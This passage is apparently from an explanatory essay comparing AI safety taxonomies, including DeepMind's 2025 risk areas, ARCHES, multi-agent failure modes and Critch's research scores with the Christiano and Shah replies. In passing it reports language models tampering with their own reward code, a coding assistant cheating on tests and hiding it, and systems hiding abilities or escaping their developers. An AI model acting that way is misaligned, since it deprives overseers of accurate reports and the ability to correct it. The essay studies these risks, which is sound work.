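The island grid is a partial exception. Most of the trained models headed for the water. Each step loses a point and drowning ends the episode, so a robot that drowns after five steps loses 5 points, compared with 50 for one that wanders for 50 steps. Only one run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal reliably.

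This is a robustness problem under the 2017 rule because R and R\* are the same on the island. But an engineer who saw it would probably add a penalty for drowning, which would change the specification. The rule can only compare R with the R\* that the test's designers wrote down. If that R\* leaves out something they care about, such as the loss of the robot, the rule classifies a fault in the specification as a lack of robustness.

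### DeepMind's division of 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It groups risks by the source of the harm, so that the risks in each group call for similar countermeasures.

| Area | Source of the harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately uses the AI to do harm, against the developer's intent | A hacker gets help with attacking critical infrastructure |
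| Misalignment | The AI knowingly does harm that the developer did not intend | The AI gives a convincing answer that it knows is wrong |
| Mistakes | The AI does harm without knowing it | An AI running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
| Structural risks | Many people, organizations or AI systems interact, and no single one is at fault | AI systems gradually take over political and economic decisions |

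Shah and colleagues say that this is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For instance, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the lab, which would be both misalignment and misuse.

The 2018 categories are still there, but they are spread across the new ones. Robustness to hostile inputs now belongs mainly to misuse, which includes users tricking a model into answering dangerous questions. Failures from missing information count as mistakes. Assurance appears under both misuse and misalignment, as stress tests and as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Here assurance is clearly a means of preventing harm rather than a fifth source of it.

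The classification of goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, has also changed. A 2022 paper with Rohin Shah as first author called it a robustness failure. The 2025 paper, which also has Shah as first author, lists it as one of two sources of misalignment. The other is specification gaming, in which the specification is incorrect, whereas in goal misgeneralization it is incomplete and several goals fit the training data. The proposed remedy is still called "robust training" and consists largely of exposing the system to more of the situations that cause failures.

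The paper also describes an experiment in which the two sources combine. Researchers trained language models in settings that rewarded small exploits, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of the models later tampered occasionally with their own code to change their reward. The models learned the small exploits from faulty rewards, then generalized from those exploits to tampering.

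Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake depends on what the AI "knows", which Shah and colleagues define very broadly to include anything in the system or its training that leads to the harm, even if the system could not put it into words. By this definition, a loan program that gives lower scores to minority applicants is misaligned, while a chatbot that jokes about death to someone at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral.

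In difficult cases, researchers would have to look inside the model to tell the difference, and the paper describes interpretability as too immature for many such uses. The 2017 rule is much easier to apply, at least on a grid where someone has written down R\*.

The main advantage of the 2025 division is that it includes misuse. Rudner and Toner noted that a well-specified system can still do harm if its designer is malicious or indifferent, and none of the three 2018 categories covers that. The 2025 version covers malicious users but not malicious developers, because it defines both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent.

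Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering should prevent most severe ones. They also leave out structural risks because addressing these often requires new norms or institutions that a developer cannot create alone. Most of the harms that Critch and Krueger worried about in 2020, which involve many people relying on many AI systems, would count as structural risks.

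## How did ARCHES classify research by numbers of people and systems?

Critch and Krueger's 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), sorts 29 directions for AI research by how many people delegate a task, how many AI systems they delegate it to, and what those people need to be able to do. Critch and Krueger were centrally concerned with structural risks, which DeepMind's 2025 plan set aside.

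### Prepotence instead of superintelligence

Critch and Krueger call an AI system prepotent if it meets two conditions. First, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Second, no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A system would still count as prepotent if people could influence the change but not halt it.

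Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger think a system could be dangerous with far less than that. A single ability might be enough, such as doing scientific research better than all human experts combined, copying itself faster than governments could respond, or persuading nations to hand over their resources. A virus can likewise kill an animal far more intelligent than itself, because it only has to get past the immune system.

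Critch and Krueger also wanted to avoid assuming that dangerous AI would behave like a rational agent with goals, as Bostrom's main arguments do. Prepotence depends only on a technology's effects, so a large collection of trading programs could be prepotent even if none of them planned anything. According to CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), prepotence is also likely to arrive before superintelligence.

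The disadvantage is that prepotence is hard to test for. People might find out that a system is unstoppable only when they try to stop it. Critch and Krueger accept this and call for a theory that would let developers recognize prepotence in advance.

ARCHES argues that prepotent AI would probably kill people by default, though not necessarily. People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. To illustrate with invented numbers, if human survival depends on 20 such conditions and a prepotent system has an independent 5 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance that all 20 remain is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

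This "human fragility argument" is about systems that nobody has tried to make safe, but developers don't choose systems at random. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the odds depend on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they don't estimate how much would be enough.

ARCHES calls a prepotent system misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment. This is much narrower than the usual meaning of misalignment. A permanent dictatorship run by machines would not count, as long as people could survive under it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained the choice by saying that computer scientists distrust vague terms, and that it is easier to agree on whether humans still exist than on which futures are as bad as extinction.

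### Two numbers and three abilities

Critch and Krueger prefer the word "delegation" to "alignment" because the meaning of alignment is fairly clear when one system serves one person, but much less clear when people disagree. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch gives the example of a gamble that would double a person's lifespan but carries a 1 percent chance of death. Some people would accept it and others would refuse, so a system that has to choose for all of them can't be aligned with everyone. A blog post responding to the interview, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), describes alignment as essentially the single/single case of delegation.

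The number of people always comes first, so single/multi means one person and several AI systems. An institution can count as one person if it is organized well enough for a system to treat it as one. Systems count as separate if information can move much faster within each one than between them.

Critch and Krueger then divide each kind of delegation by three human abilities:

- **Comprehension** is understanding how a system works and what it will do.
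- **Instruction** is telling the system what to do.
- **Control** is keeping or regaining charge of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail.

ARCHES compares delegating to an AI system to a chief executive, Alice, delegating to her employee Bob. Alice has to know what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his access to the building if he starts behaving erratically. Because unplugging a machine overrides every other instruction, ARCHES treats it as control, although it could also be called an instruction.

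The 29 directions are spread unevenly across the grid.

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 7 | 29 |

Twenty of the 29 directions involve only one human stakeholder, even though ARCHES stresses the need to plan for several. This is partly because Critch and Krueger put any direction that is useful in several parts of the grid in the earliest one. For example, tools for understanding a system count as single/single even though a committee could use them too. Research on detecting hostile relationships between AI systems counts as single/multi, although one of its examples is a war between systems built by rival teams. The totals therefore understate how much of the research is relevant to multi/multi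 delegation, and they do not measure importance.

The single/multi control cell is empty because Critch and Krueger could describe problems there but could not identify research to start on. One problem is that a shutdown procedure may be safe for each system but not for all of them at once, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor takes a sick day but not if every doctor does. Another is that some systems may keep running after the rest have stopped, like pilots taking off while air traffic controllers are on strike.

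ARCHES predicts that single/single delegation will quickly become multi/multi delegation. Once a powerful system works, outsiders will want some control over it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also sell copies, and rivals can build their own. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to competing firms contributed to a sudden stock market crash, and more capable systems could interact in more damaging ways.

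Critch and Krueger also give a reason for optimism. In 1987, countries agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. Critch and Krueger don't predict whether people would cooperate as well over AI, but they think it wise to work on the technical problems before anyone urgently needs the answers.

### Four of the 29 directions

One single/single research direction is to build systems that report their confidence accurately. About 90 percent of the statements such a system rates as about 90 percent likely should be true. Critch and Krueger give the example of an adviser who says an investment has a 99 percent chance of doubling. Only 65 percent of the adviser's earlier tips with a claimed chance above 95 percent actually doubled, so the 99 percent figure is unreliable. A well-calibrated system could estimate whether another AI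 is safe to deploy, or hand a decision to people when its own confidence is low. A system as overconfident as the adviser would often go ahead when it should have handed over the decision.

For single/multi delegation, ARCHES suggests arranging AI systems in a hierarchy like that of a large company, with some systems acting as middle managers that write reports people can read. The number of systems a person can oversee then grows exponentially with the number of levels. If each manager can supervise ten others, three levels below the person at the top reach 1,000 systems, and six reach a million. This hierarchy is one answer to the problem that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. However, the reports may be plausible but inaccurate, and a company in a hurry may employ too few people to read them.

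A multi/single direction concerns the privacy of a committee that oversees an AI system. A member who suspects that the system is misaligned may hesitate to propose shutting it down, because the proposal might fail and the system might learn of it and make a later shutdown harder. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggest adapting methods that stop software from discriminating by race or sex, so that the system ignores the committee's private discussions even if it learns about them. But nobody may notice the leak, since the system doesn't act on it.

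The next direction on their list is nearly the opposite, having the system model how the committee deliberates so that it can work out what the members would decide if they had time for a longer meeting. Critch and Krueger acknowledge the conflict and say that finding a way to serve both aims may be an important problem in itself.

The last of the 29 directions, under multi/multi control, is to find economic and social roles in which there is little incentive to replace a person with an AI system. ARCHES gives the example of a small business owner who writes a blog. To keep up with competitors in search rankings, she lets a specialist firm choose the layout, then choose the headlines, and finally write the posts. AI systems could displace people in the same gradual way because they are faster, make better decisions or are easier to trust.

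Trust between programs can be studied mathematically. Two programs are in a "program equilibrium" if neither owner would want to replace their program after reading the other one. Soares and Fallenstein considered a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy. Critch showed in 2019 that different programs can also cooperate in this game if they can read each other's code and prove facts about what the other will do.

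People can't publish their source code, so an economy that relied on such proofs might exclude them. Critch and Krueger propose modelling a person H with a program P that predicts the person's behaviour well, and looking for an AI system Q that is in equilibrium with P. Finding one would give some assurance that the relationship between H and Q will be stable. The strength of that assurance depends on how well P models H, and human behaviour is hard to predict.

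### Dangerous deployments and hazardous conditions

Critch and Krueger sort risks into two tiers by how directly they lead to extinction. Tier 1 consists of the ways misaligned prepotent AI could come into use. They classify each case by asking questions in order and stopping at the first "yes".

| Question | Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was no single team mainly responsible for developing it? | Uncoordinated development | One group's system learns a crucial ability from an algorithm that another group has published |
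| Did the team fail to see that it was or would become prepotent? | Unrecognized prepotence | The system hides some of its abilities |
| Did the team fail to see that it was or would become misaligned? | Unrecognized misalignment | The team knows the system is powerful but overestimates how safe it is |
| Did deployment happen without the team's permission? | Involuntary deployment | Hackers steal the system, or it escapes |
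| None of the above | Voluntary deployment | The developers are malicious, indifferent or misled |

The list is exhaustive because the last type covers everything that remains. But each case gets only one label, even if several things went wrong. If a system hides both its abilities and the danger it poses, the scheme classifies the result only as unrecognized prepotence. This makes sorting easier, but someone investigating the causes would want to record both failures.

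Tier 2 consists of social conditions that make those deployments more likely. Critch and Krueger describe four: races between developers, the economic displacement of people, human enfeeblement, and poor public discussion of the risks. They don't claim the list is complete. Enfeeblement means that people lose mental or physical abilities because machines do so much for them. They could then mismanage dangerous technology they have inherited.

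Displacement is an example of how one tier leads to the other. Automated companies might outcompete human ones in finance and manufacturing, then in mining and forestry. Together they may eventually be able to run and expand an economy without people, who would then have nothing to bargain with. The machine economy as a whole could be prepotent although nobody was responsible for building it, so this is a case of uncoordinated development. Its pollution or use of resources might make the Earth uninhabitable even if no individual system was hostile.

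Public discussion could deteriorate because of false alarms, party politics, secrecy or the association with science fiction. Critch and Krueger propose no technical research for this problem and suggest that social science might help.

### A warning for every direction

ARCHES discusses how each research direction could do harm, which was unusual in computer science. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 statement in which a group of computing researchers compared their field to doctors who write about a treatment's benefits but never its side effects. By 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required authors to describe the negative as well as the positive effects of their work.

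Some of the warnings cast doubt on the research. A system that can infer what people believe might understand its users better, but it might also absorb most of human knowledge from the internet, which would remove one of the main barriers to prepotence. A good theory of reasoning with limited computing power might help people predict what AI can do, but it would also make AI research more efficient. Critch and Krueger say it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the overall risk. The mildest warning, for corrigibility, is mainly that a method may fail in a more dangerous system than the one developers tested it on.

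One multi/multi research direction in ARCHES is to work out how much computing power and other resources a group would need to build prepotent AI, so that authorities know whom to inspect. But laboratories might buy just less computing power than would trigger an inspection, much as drivers tend to travel at or near the speed limit. If the threshold were published, malicious groups would also learn what to acquire.

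Progress on single/single delegation may help researchers understand multi/multi delegation, but it also makes AI systems useful enough to sell. If companies deploy these systems widely before anyone understands how they interact, research meant to improve safety may make the world more dangerous. The distinction between the benefits of research and the benefits of deployment is one of the most useful ideas in ARCHES, because it doesn't appear in any of the grid's twelve cells.

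Critch and Krueger call their way of assessing effects "highly rudimentary". They list possible harms and benefits without estimating how likely or large they are, so a reader can't tell from the list whether a research direction is worth pursuing. They kept directions with harmful side effects because they thought excluding them would have left "a very empty document".

### The comparison with five earlier agendas

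Critch and Krueger compare ARCHES with five technical agendas: the four from 2014 to 2016, and a 2018 agenda by Leike, Krueger and others on training AI systems with a reward function learned from human feedback. They find no direct discussion of existential risk in any of the five. In their view, only the Russell agenda directly addresses systems that serve several stakeholders, through its research on law and ethics.

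The finding about existential risk depends heavily on the word "direct". Critch and Krueger note that Soares and Fallenstein cite an essay by Yudkowsky on AI and global risk, and that the 2016 MIRI agenda cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Taylor et al. call reducing "the risk of catastrophe" from programmers' mistakes a shared human value. The agendas discuss extinction less often than ARCHES does, but some were clearly written with disasters on that scale in mind.

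Critch goes further in the Future of Life Institute interview, saying that a reader could take an excerpt from any page of the 2014 agenda and pretend it was about household robots or film recommendations. He means this as praise, since it helps the work fit in with ordinary research. But the claim is hard to believe of the section on Vingean reflection, which is about how an agent could trust a successor more intelligent than itself.

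The finding about stakeholders is better supported. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a program playing against its copy, which involves two agents but no people with conflicting wishes. They warn against giving a few people total control, but don't make shared control a research topic. Amodei and colleagues treat policy and abuse as related topics, outside their five research problems.

Both findings apply only to technical agendas. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already discussed extinction, international treaties and workers who lose their economic value. Their survey also covers the AGI Nanny, which would be an extreme version of what Critch and Krueger call an existential safety system. Such a system is an organization of people, machines or both whose main purpose is to protect humanity from existential risks. ARCHES added a way to turn these concerns into problems for computer scientists.

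### Races, shared control and the missing training failures

The scheme's main strength is that it makes a race between laboratories a research problem as well as a political one. Critch and Krueger suggest that rivals would have less reason to race if several of them could control the same AI system. For example, if two laboratories each believed they would win, a mediator they both trusted could help them agree on the likely winner, which would then get slightly more influence in a joint project.

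In theory, two people who start with the same assumptions and reason by the rules of probability can bring their estimates within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information. That is about 100 bits for a margin of 0.1 and about 10,000 for 0.01. Rival laboratories are unlikely to start with the same assumptions, so this result is more a starting point than a method they could use.

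Shared oversight can also create problems. Companies that cooperate on safety might collude against their customers, and committee members might talk each other into a bad decision. Letting every member shut down the system would protect against one reckless partner, but members might use this power so often that the system became useless, or they might threaten to use it to get their way. ARCHES discusses these problems in some detail, though they had little relevance to the earlier technical agendas.

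ARCHES covers training failures much less. It has no research direction for distributional shift, safe exploration, or systems that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. It repeatedly mentions deception as a danger, and one direction concerns whether a system could learn to deceive developers who can see some of its workings, but none is mainly about detecting deception. One reason for these gaps is that Critch and Krueger avoided assumptions about what kind of AI would be dangerous, and training failures depend on the kind of system.

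Critch gives another reason in the Future of Life Institute interview. He expects industry to work on robustness anyway, because companies such as Uber and Google need products that keep working when conditions change. He is more worried about problems that are hard, unprofitable and nobody's responsibility, such as getting AI systems from different countries to cooperate.

The commercial argument is convincing for a car that can't drive in the rain, because passengers will notice. It is less convincing for a system that works well while pursuing the wrong goal, since customers may have nothing to complain about until it is too late.

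Critch and Krueger leave out most present-day harms to keep the report focused, and say the omission is not a judgment on how important those harms are. They expect research on fairness and accountability to become relevant to human survival as AI grows more powerful. In the interview, Critch criticizes people who get angry when others worry about unfair lending instead of extinction, because both groups need a field that is willing to discuss what could go wrong.

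ARCHES also does not rank its 29 directions or estimate how likely extinction is. Critch wanted the report to be useful both to readers who put the risk at 1 percent and to those who put it at 30 percent. That makes sense for an introduction, but it gives researchers little help in choosing among the directions. Critch later scored research areas by their value for existential safety, and other researchers disputed the scores.

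## Does aligning single systems settle multi-agent safety?

Critch and Krueger's grid shows how many people and AI systems are involved, but not how the systems interact. Two other schemes from the period address this, one by listing the ways interacting systems fail and the other by listing the abilities they would need to cooperate. Neither establishes how much danger would remain if every system did what its owner wanted. Critch argued in late 2020 that a great deal would remain, but Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah were not convinced.

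### Five ways for interacting systems to fail

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends Goodhart's law to several agents. Each agent has a goal and an imperfect metric for it. A multi-agent failure occurs when other agents' actions lead an agent that can do well in some situations to harm its own results, even if no agent is malicious.

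| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fishing fleets in different regions each take a modest catch, and the whole fish population collapses |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Research groups put so much effort into competing for grants that they do less research |
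| Adversarial optimization | An opponent exploits the gaps in another agent's model | A trader makes real trades to start a price movement and profits when others follow |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A trader posts orders and quickly cancels them to mislead other traders |
| Goal co-option | An opponent tampers with a computer system that the agent runs on or relies on | An attacker changes some of the labels in an agent's training data |

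In one of Manheim's models of accidental steering, the shared score drops once a threshold is crossed. With invented numbers, suppose four fleets share a sea that can sustain a total catch of 100 tonnes. The score equals the total catch if that is 100 tonnes or less, and the negative of the total catch if it is more. If each fleet takes 24 tonnes, the score is 96. If each takes 26, every fleet's own metric improves by two, but the total is 104 and the score falls to −104, which no fleet could have predicted from its own catch alone.

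Simple programs can produce runaway effects too. Manheim cites two price-setting programs on Amazon that raised the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Suppose one program always charges 99 percent of its rival's price, and the rival charges 130 percent of the first program's price. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3 = 1.287, so a $50 book costs about $15 million after 50 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

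Coordination failures can waste resources even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose two laboratories have $100 each and divide a shared computer in proportion to their bids. If both bid $10, each gets half the computer and has $90 left for research. If both bid $40, each still gets half but has only $60 left.

In the other three classes, an opponent exploits a victim, and making the victim more cautious may not help. Manheim considers agents that settle for a good enough option instead of the best one. Settling can keep an agent from exploiting others or pushing its own metric too far, but it does not protect the agent from others that set out to exploit it.

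Manheim uses poker to show why interaction is much harder to model. Without betting, there are about 2.8 trillion possible situations in a two-player game of Texas Hold'em and 3.3 quadrillion in a three-player game. Betting makes the game even harder to model, because each player has to infer the others' cards from bets that may be bluffs.

Manheim calls the list conceptually complete, but acknowledges that most of the examples involve two parties and that larger groups might fail in more specific ways. A less obvious limit is that the definition requires an agent to harm itself. If several pricing programs keep prices high together and all their owners profit, no agent has failed in this sense, even though customers pay more.

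### Four abilities for cooperation

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, approach the subject from the other side. They define cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, and they name four abilities this requires. Their main example is traffic:

- **Understanding** other agents' goals, beliefs and abilities. A self-driving car should be able to tell whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
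- **Communication**, including ways to overcome mistrust. The car should be able to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
- **Commitment**, so that others can rely on a promise. A driver may let another car into the lane only if that car is certain to move on and not stay there.
- **Institutions**, which range from informal norms to legal systems. A city might charge drivers for using crowded roads.

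Countries need the same abilities to prepare for a pandemic. Governments have to understand each other well enough to agree on a fair division of the costs. They also have to report outbreaks honestly and keep their promises to share supplies during a crisis, when the pressure to break them is greatest. All of this requires competent and legitimate global institutions.

Another of the traffic examples shows why obedient machines might not be enough. A driver waiting for a parking space is blocking the cars behind. The driver would gladly let them pass, but one of them might take the space. Even if every car were self-driving and did exactly what its owner wanted, the cars behind would still be stuck, because they have no way to commit to leaving the space and so can't prove that they won't take it.

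An engineer about to release a trading program can test for each of Manheim's classes of failure, but the classes give no guidance on what to build. The four abilities do, though they are less useful for diagnosis, because a single coordination failure might come from poor communication, a lack of commitment or a missing institution. Goal co-option, which is mostly a computer security problem, matches none of the four abilities.

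Abilities can also be misused, so improving them is not as clearly good as reducing failures. A trading program that understands other traders well can cooperate with them or trick them. Dafoe and colleagues warn that agents may use cooperative skills to exclude others, and that some of these skills are close to those needed for coercion. Whether cooperation is good depends on whose welfare is counted.

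The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report on multi-agent risks combines the two approaches. It sorts failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination (they want the same thing but fail to achieve it), conflict (their goals differ) and collusion (they cooperate in ways people don't want). Collusion covers the pricing programs that Manheim's definition leaves out. The report then lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, including difficulty making commitments.

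### Critch's scores for ten research areas

Six months after ARCHES, Critch (2020) gave ten existing fields scores out of 10 in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had made almost no allowance for other researchers' opinions.

Helpfulness measures how much new work in a field would reduce existential risk, given that anyone can use the results, including people who don't care about safety. Educational value measures how much researchers who care about safety would learn from working in the field. Neglect compares the field's technical progress with the progress Critch thinks it needs, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. The 2030 figures are forecasts.

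| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
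| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Out-of-distribution robustness addresses what Amodei and colleagues called distributional shift. Preference learning includes the methods for learning rewards from people that took up much of Everitt and colleagues' review. Two central problems of earlier agendas therefore share the lowest score for helpfulness.

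Computational social choice studies how algorithms can turn many people's wishes into a group decision. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do. Critch compared technology companies with drug companies, which must be certified to make synthetic viruses and must accept outside audits. In 2020, nothing similar applied to a company developing dangerous AI in private. He hoped that researchers who studied accountable products would come to expect accountable companies.

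Research on many agents does not always score higher. Critch gives multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness because he expects companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of machines that interact quickly with each other. Interpretability gets 8, although it can involve just one person and one system, partly because rival institutions and countries may find it easier to make agreements if they can see how each other's AI works.

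Critch doesn't combine the scores into a ranking, but multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a rough one. On the 2020 figures, accountability comes first with 56, interpretability second with 48, and preference learning last with 1. On the 2030 forecasts, accountability is still first with 40, but interpretability falls to 16, behind agent foundations with 21. A student choosing a career might therefore pick a different area from someone with a year to work in the field.

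### Why Critch expected alignment to fall short

The low scores for robustness and preference learning rest on an argument about companies, and the high scores for social choice and accountability rest on what happens after those companies succeed. Critch's reasoning has five steps:

1. Companies need products that work reliably and give customers what they want, so they will fund research on robustness and preferences anyway.
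2. Further progress in these fields mainly brings release dates forward, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on AI.
3. Once companies can build powerful systems that do what a user wants, they will come under economic, social and political pressure to sell them. Such systems will spread widely.
4. The result will be a society too fast and complicated for people to monitor, and current laws are not ready to manage it.
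5. People will therefore need algorithms that hold other algorithms to account. Researchers should start developing these now, because if people leave the job to future AI systems, they will find it hard to check the answers.

Critch believes that technical research can make regulation more likely. If the public demands that AI systems be fair and the necessary methods are ten years away, companies can say that the demand is impossible to meet. That excuse is harder to believe if researchers have already published a partial solution. He calls this anticipating, legitimizing and fulfilling "governance demands".

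He also argues from scale. Suppose AI systems perform some operation a million times, such as upgrading another system, and a single failure could be catastrophic. If failures are independent, each operation has to be about 99.99994 percent safe for even a 55 percent chance of no failures. At 99.99 percent, that chance is practically zero.

This is a good reason not to accept "nearly aligned" systems, but it seems at odds with the score of 1 for robustness. Critch himself asks how anyone could know that an operation will be safe a million times after it was safe a thousand times in controlled conditions. Christiano replied that this is essentially what robustness research tries to find out.

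### Christiano and Shah's replies

Christiano's first objection in the comments on Critch's post was to the claim that better research would lead to earlier release. Critch assumed that companies release a product once it reaches a certain level of reliability. Christiano thought they would weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed.

Suppose a system scores 70 for reliability and 56 for speed, and both scores rise by 2 points a month. New research then doubles the monthly gain in reliability to 4 points.

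| When the company releases the system | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 82 | After 6 months, with reliability 82 | After 3 months, with reliability 82 |
| When reliability and speed add up to 150 | After 6 months, with reliability 82 and speed 68 | After 4 months, with reliability 86 and speed 64 |

The research only brings the release forward under the first rule, but also makes the product safer under the second. Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. Neither he nor Christiano offered data on actual releases. Christiano's rule seems more realistic for products that compete on several qualities, but even under it, the research leaves society less time to prepare.

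Christiano also defended alignment more directly. He argued that AI systems may try to do things nobody wants, which could be very bad if they are much more competent than people, and that giving developers better control over what their systems try to do reduces this danger. Critch had named only two ways alignment could help with existential safety: as a metaphor for governing AI worldwide, and as a tool for building powerful systems meant to make the world safer. He thought the second came close to taking over the world. Christiano called that a leap, because aligned systems could also help people negotiate or draft agreements.

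Christiano argued that if a company can align a system with one person, it can probably align one with a firm or a government too. Systems that represent different people could then deal with each other through markets and democracies. Those institutions would need improvement, but he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

Critch replied that giving every individual a more powerful assistant does not make society healthier, and may speed up its decline. In his view, a system also has to fit into society, meaning that other people can see what it is doing and that it is fair to them. Otherwise they will fight over it. He thought systems needed these qualities from the start to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3 or 1 percent.

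The parking example supports both. An assistant that negotiates well might propose a deal to the waiting driver, as Christiano would expect. But the deal only works if that driver has a reason to trust it, and the assistant's loyalty to its own passenger doesn't provide one.

Shah argued that even someone who accepted Critch's priorities should value much of the work Critch had scored lowest. Most governance demands will be for systems to have some property that is hard to define, such as fairness. To meet them, developers must decide which behaviour counts, train the system to behave that way (specification), and make sure it still does so in new situations (robustness). Shah's example was a rule that language systems must almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

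This is a convincing objection to the score of 1. A law against such deception would be of little use if nobody knew how to train a system to obey it. Shah supported technical work on governance but disagreed about which risk was larger. He estimated a 10 percent chance of an existentially bad failure to align systems with what people intend, assuming nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future. He was also much more optimistic than Critch about governance.

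Another commenter, Nisan, would have accepted Critch's view if products that passed a company's internal review and avoided immediate lawsuits were aligned well enough not to end the world, but thought this unlikely. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, pointed out that regulators already make such companies document their development process and can keep a product off the market. Regulators could do the same for AI without any new algorithms, which weakens the claim that technical research has to come first, at least for audits.

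Daniel Filan objected that some demands for accountability are unjust or ineffective. For instance, large companies may influence regulations to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should focus on legitimate demands. He still valued Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, because with it governments had begun to decide how companies may use data, and they could improve it later.

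### Disasters without a single culprit

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gave several concrete accounts of how aligned systems could lead to extinction, which the debate had lacked. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. For example, if one person in a group walking to a restaurant stops to look in a window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It makes little difference who walks in front.

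The main story is a fuller version of the machine economy in ARCHES. Companies buy software that does managers' work, and firms that don't automate fall behind. The automated firms form a self-sufficient "production web". People enjoy cheap goods, and regulators can't show that anyone has been harmed. Eventually the firms use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

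Critch then changes the story's details so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. He says that making individual systems care more about people would help, but so would reducing the pressure to compete, and both may be necessary.

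The production web is a less clear case of *aligned* systems causing a disaster. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque networks that training has tuned for productive business practices. That sounds like systems learning the wrong goal in training, which is a single-system failure. If the software truly served the shareholders, it should warn them before the oxygen ran out. One possible answer is that every board tells its software to stop checking in, because firms that wait for approval lose business. The software then obeys its owners, but its decisions drift away from what they would have wanted.

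In another story, two countries each promise total retaliation if attacked and build a system to detect attacks. One system raises a false alarm, and everyone dies. The outcome is the same whether a machine or an official gives the order, since the official believes the alarm. A more reliable detector would reduce the risk, as Critch acknowledges, but so would ending a standoff in which one error can kill everyone. The story therefore supports work on both the systems and the relationship between them.

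### The dispute after 2025

Developments since 2025 count against the idea that commercial incentives would be enough to align single systems. Companies have a commercial reason to want programming assistants that solve the actual problem, yet the one described in the 2025 Singapore Consensus learned to cheat on tests and hide it. Çağatan and Zhao's attempts to prevent reward hacking in small language models also failed. Industry did work on these problems, as Critch predicted, but had not solved them. This supports Christiano and Shah's view that work on them is worth doing.

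Critch's claim that interactions would get too little attention has held up better. DeepMind's 2025 safety plan leaves structural risks aside. The 2026 Singapore Consensus and its companion report suggest that agents are spreading before anyone has settled how groups of them should behave.

None of this shows that interactions are the larger danger. The Cooperative AI Foundation's categories help explain why loyal agents could collude or fight, but they don't show how often such failures would end in catastrophe. The cheating systems show that alignment is unfinished, but they don't show that finishing it would be enough. Aligning single systems does not settle multi-agent safety, because two loyal agents with opposed owners can still end up in a conflict that harms both. It would still remove one cause of such failures and could make the other causes easier to deal with.

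### The 2030 neglect forecasts so far

With about three years to go, Critch seems to have predicted where attention would go better than how much progress it would bring. He expected robustness to attract plenty of work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count of papers suggests it has. But his scores measure whether technical progress is adequate, and several look too optimistic.

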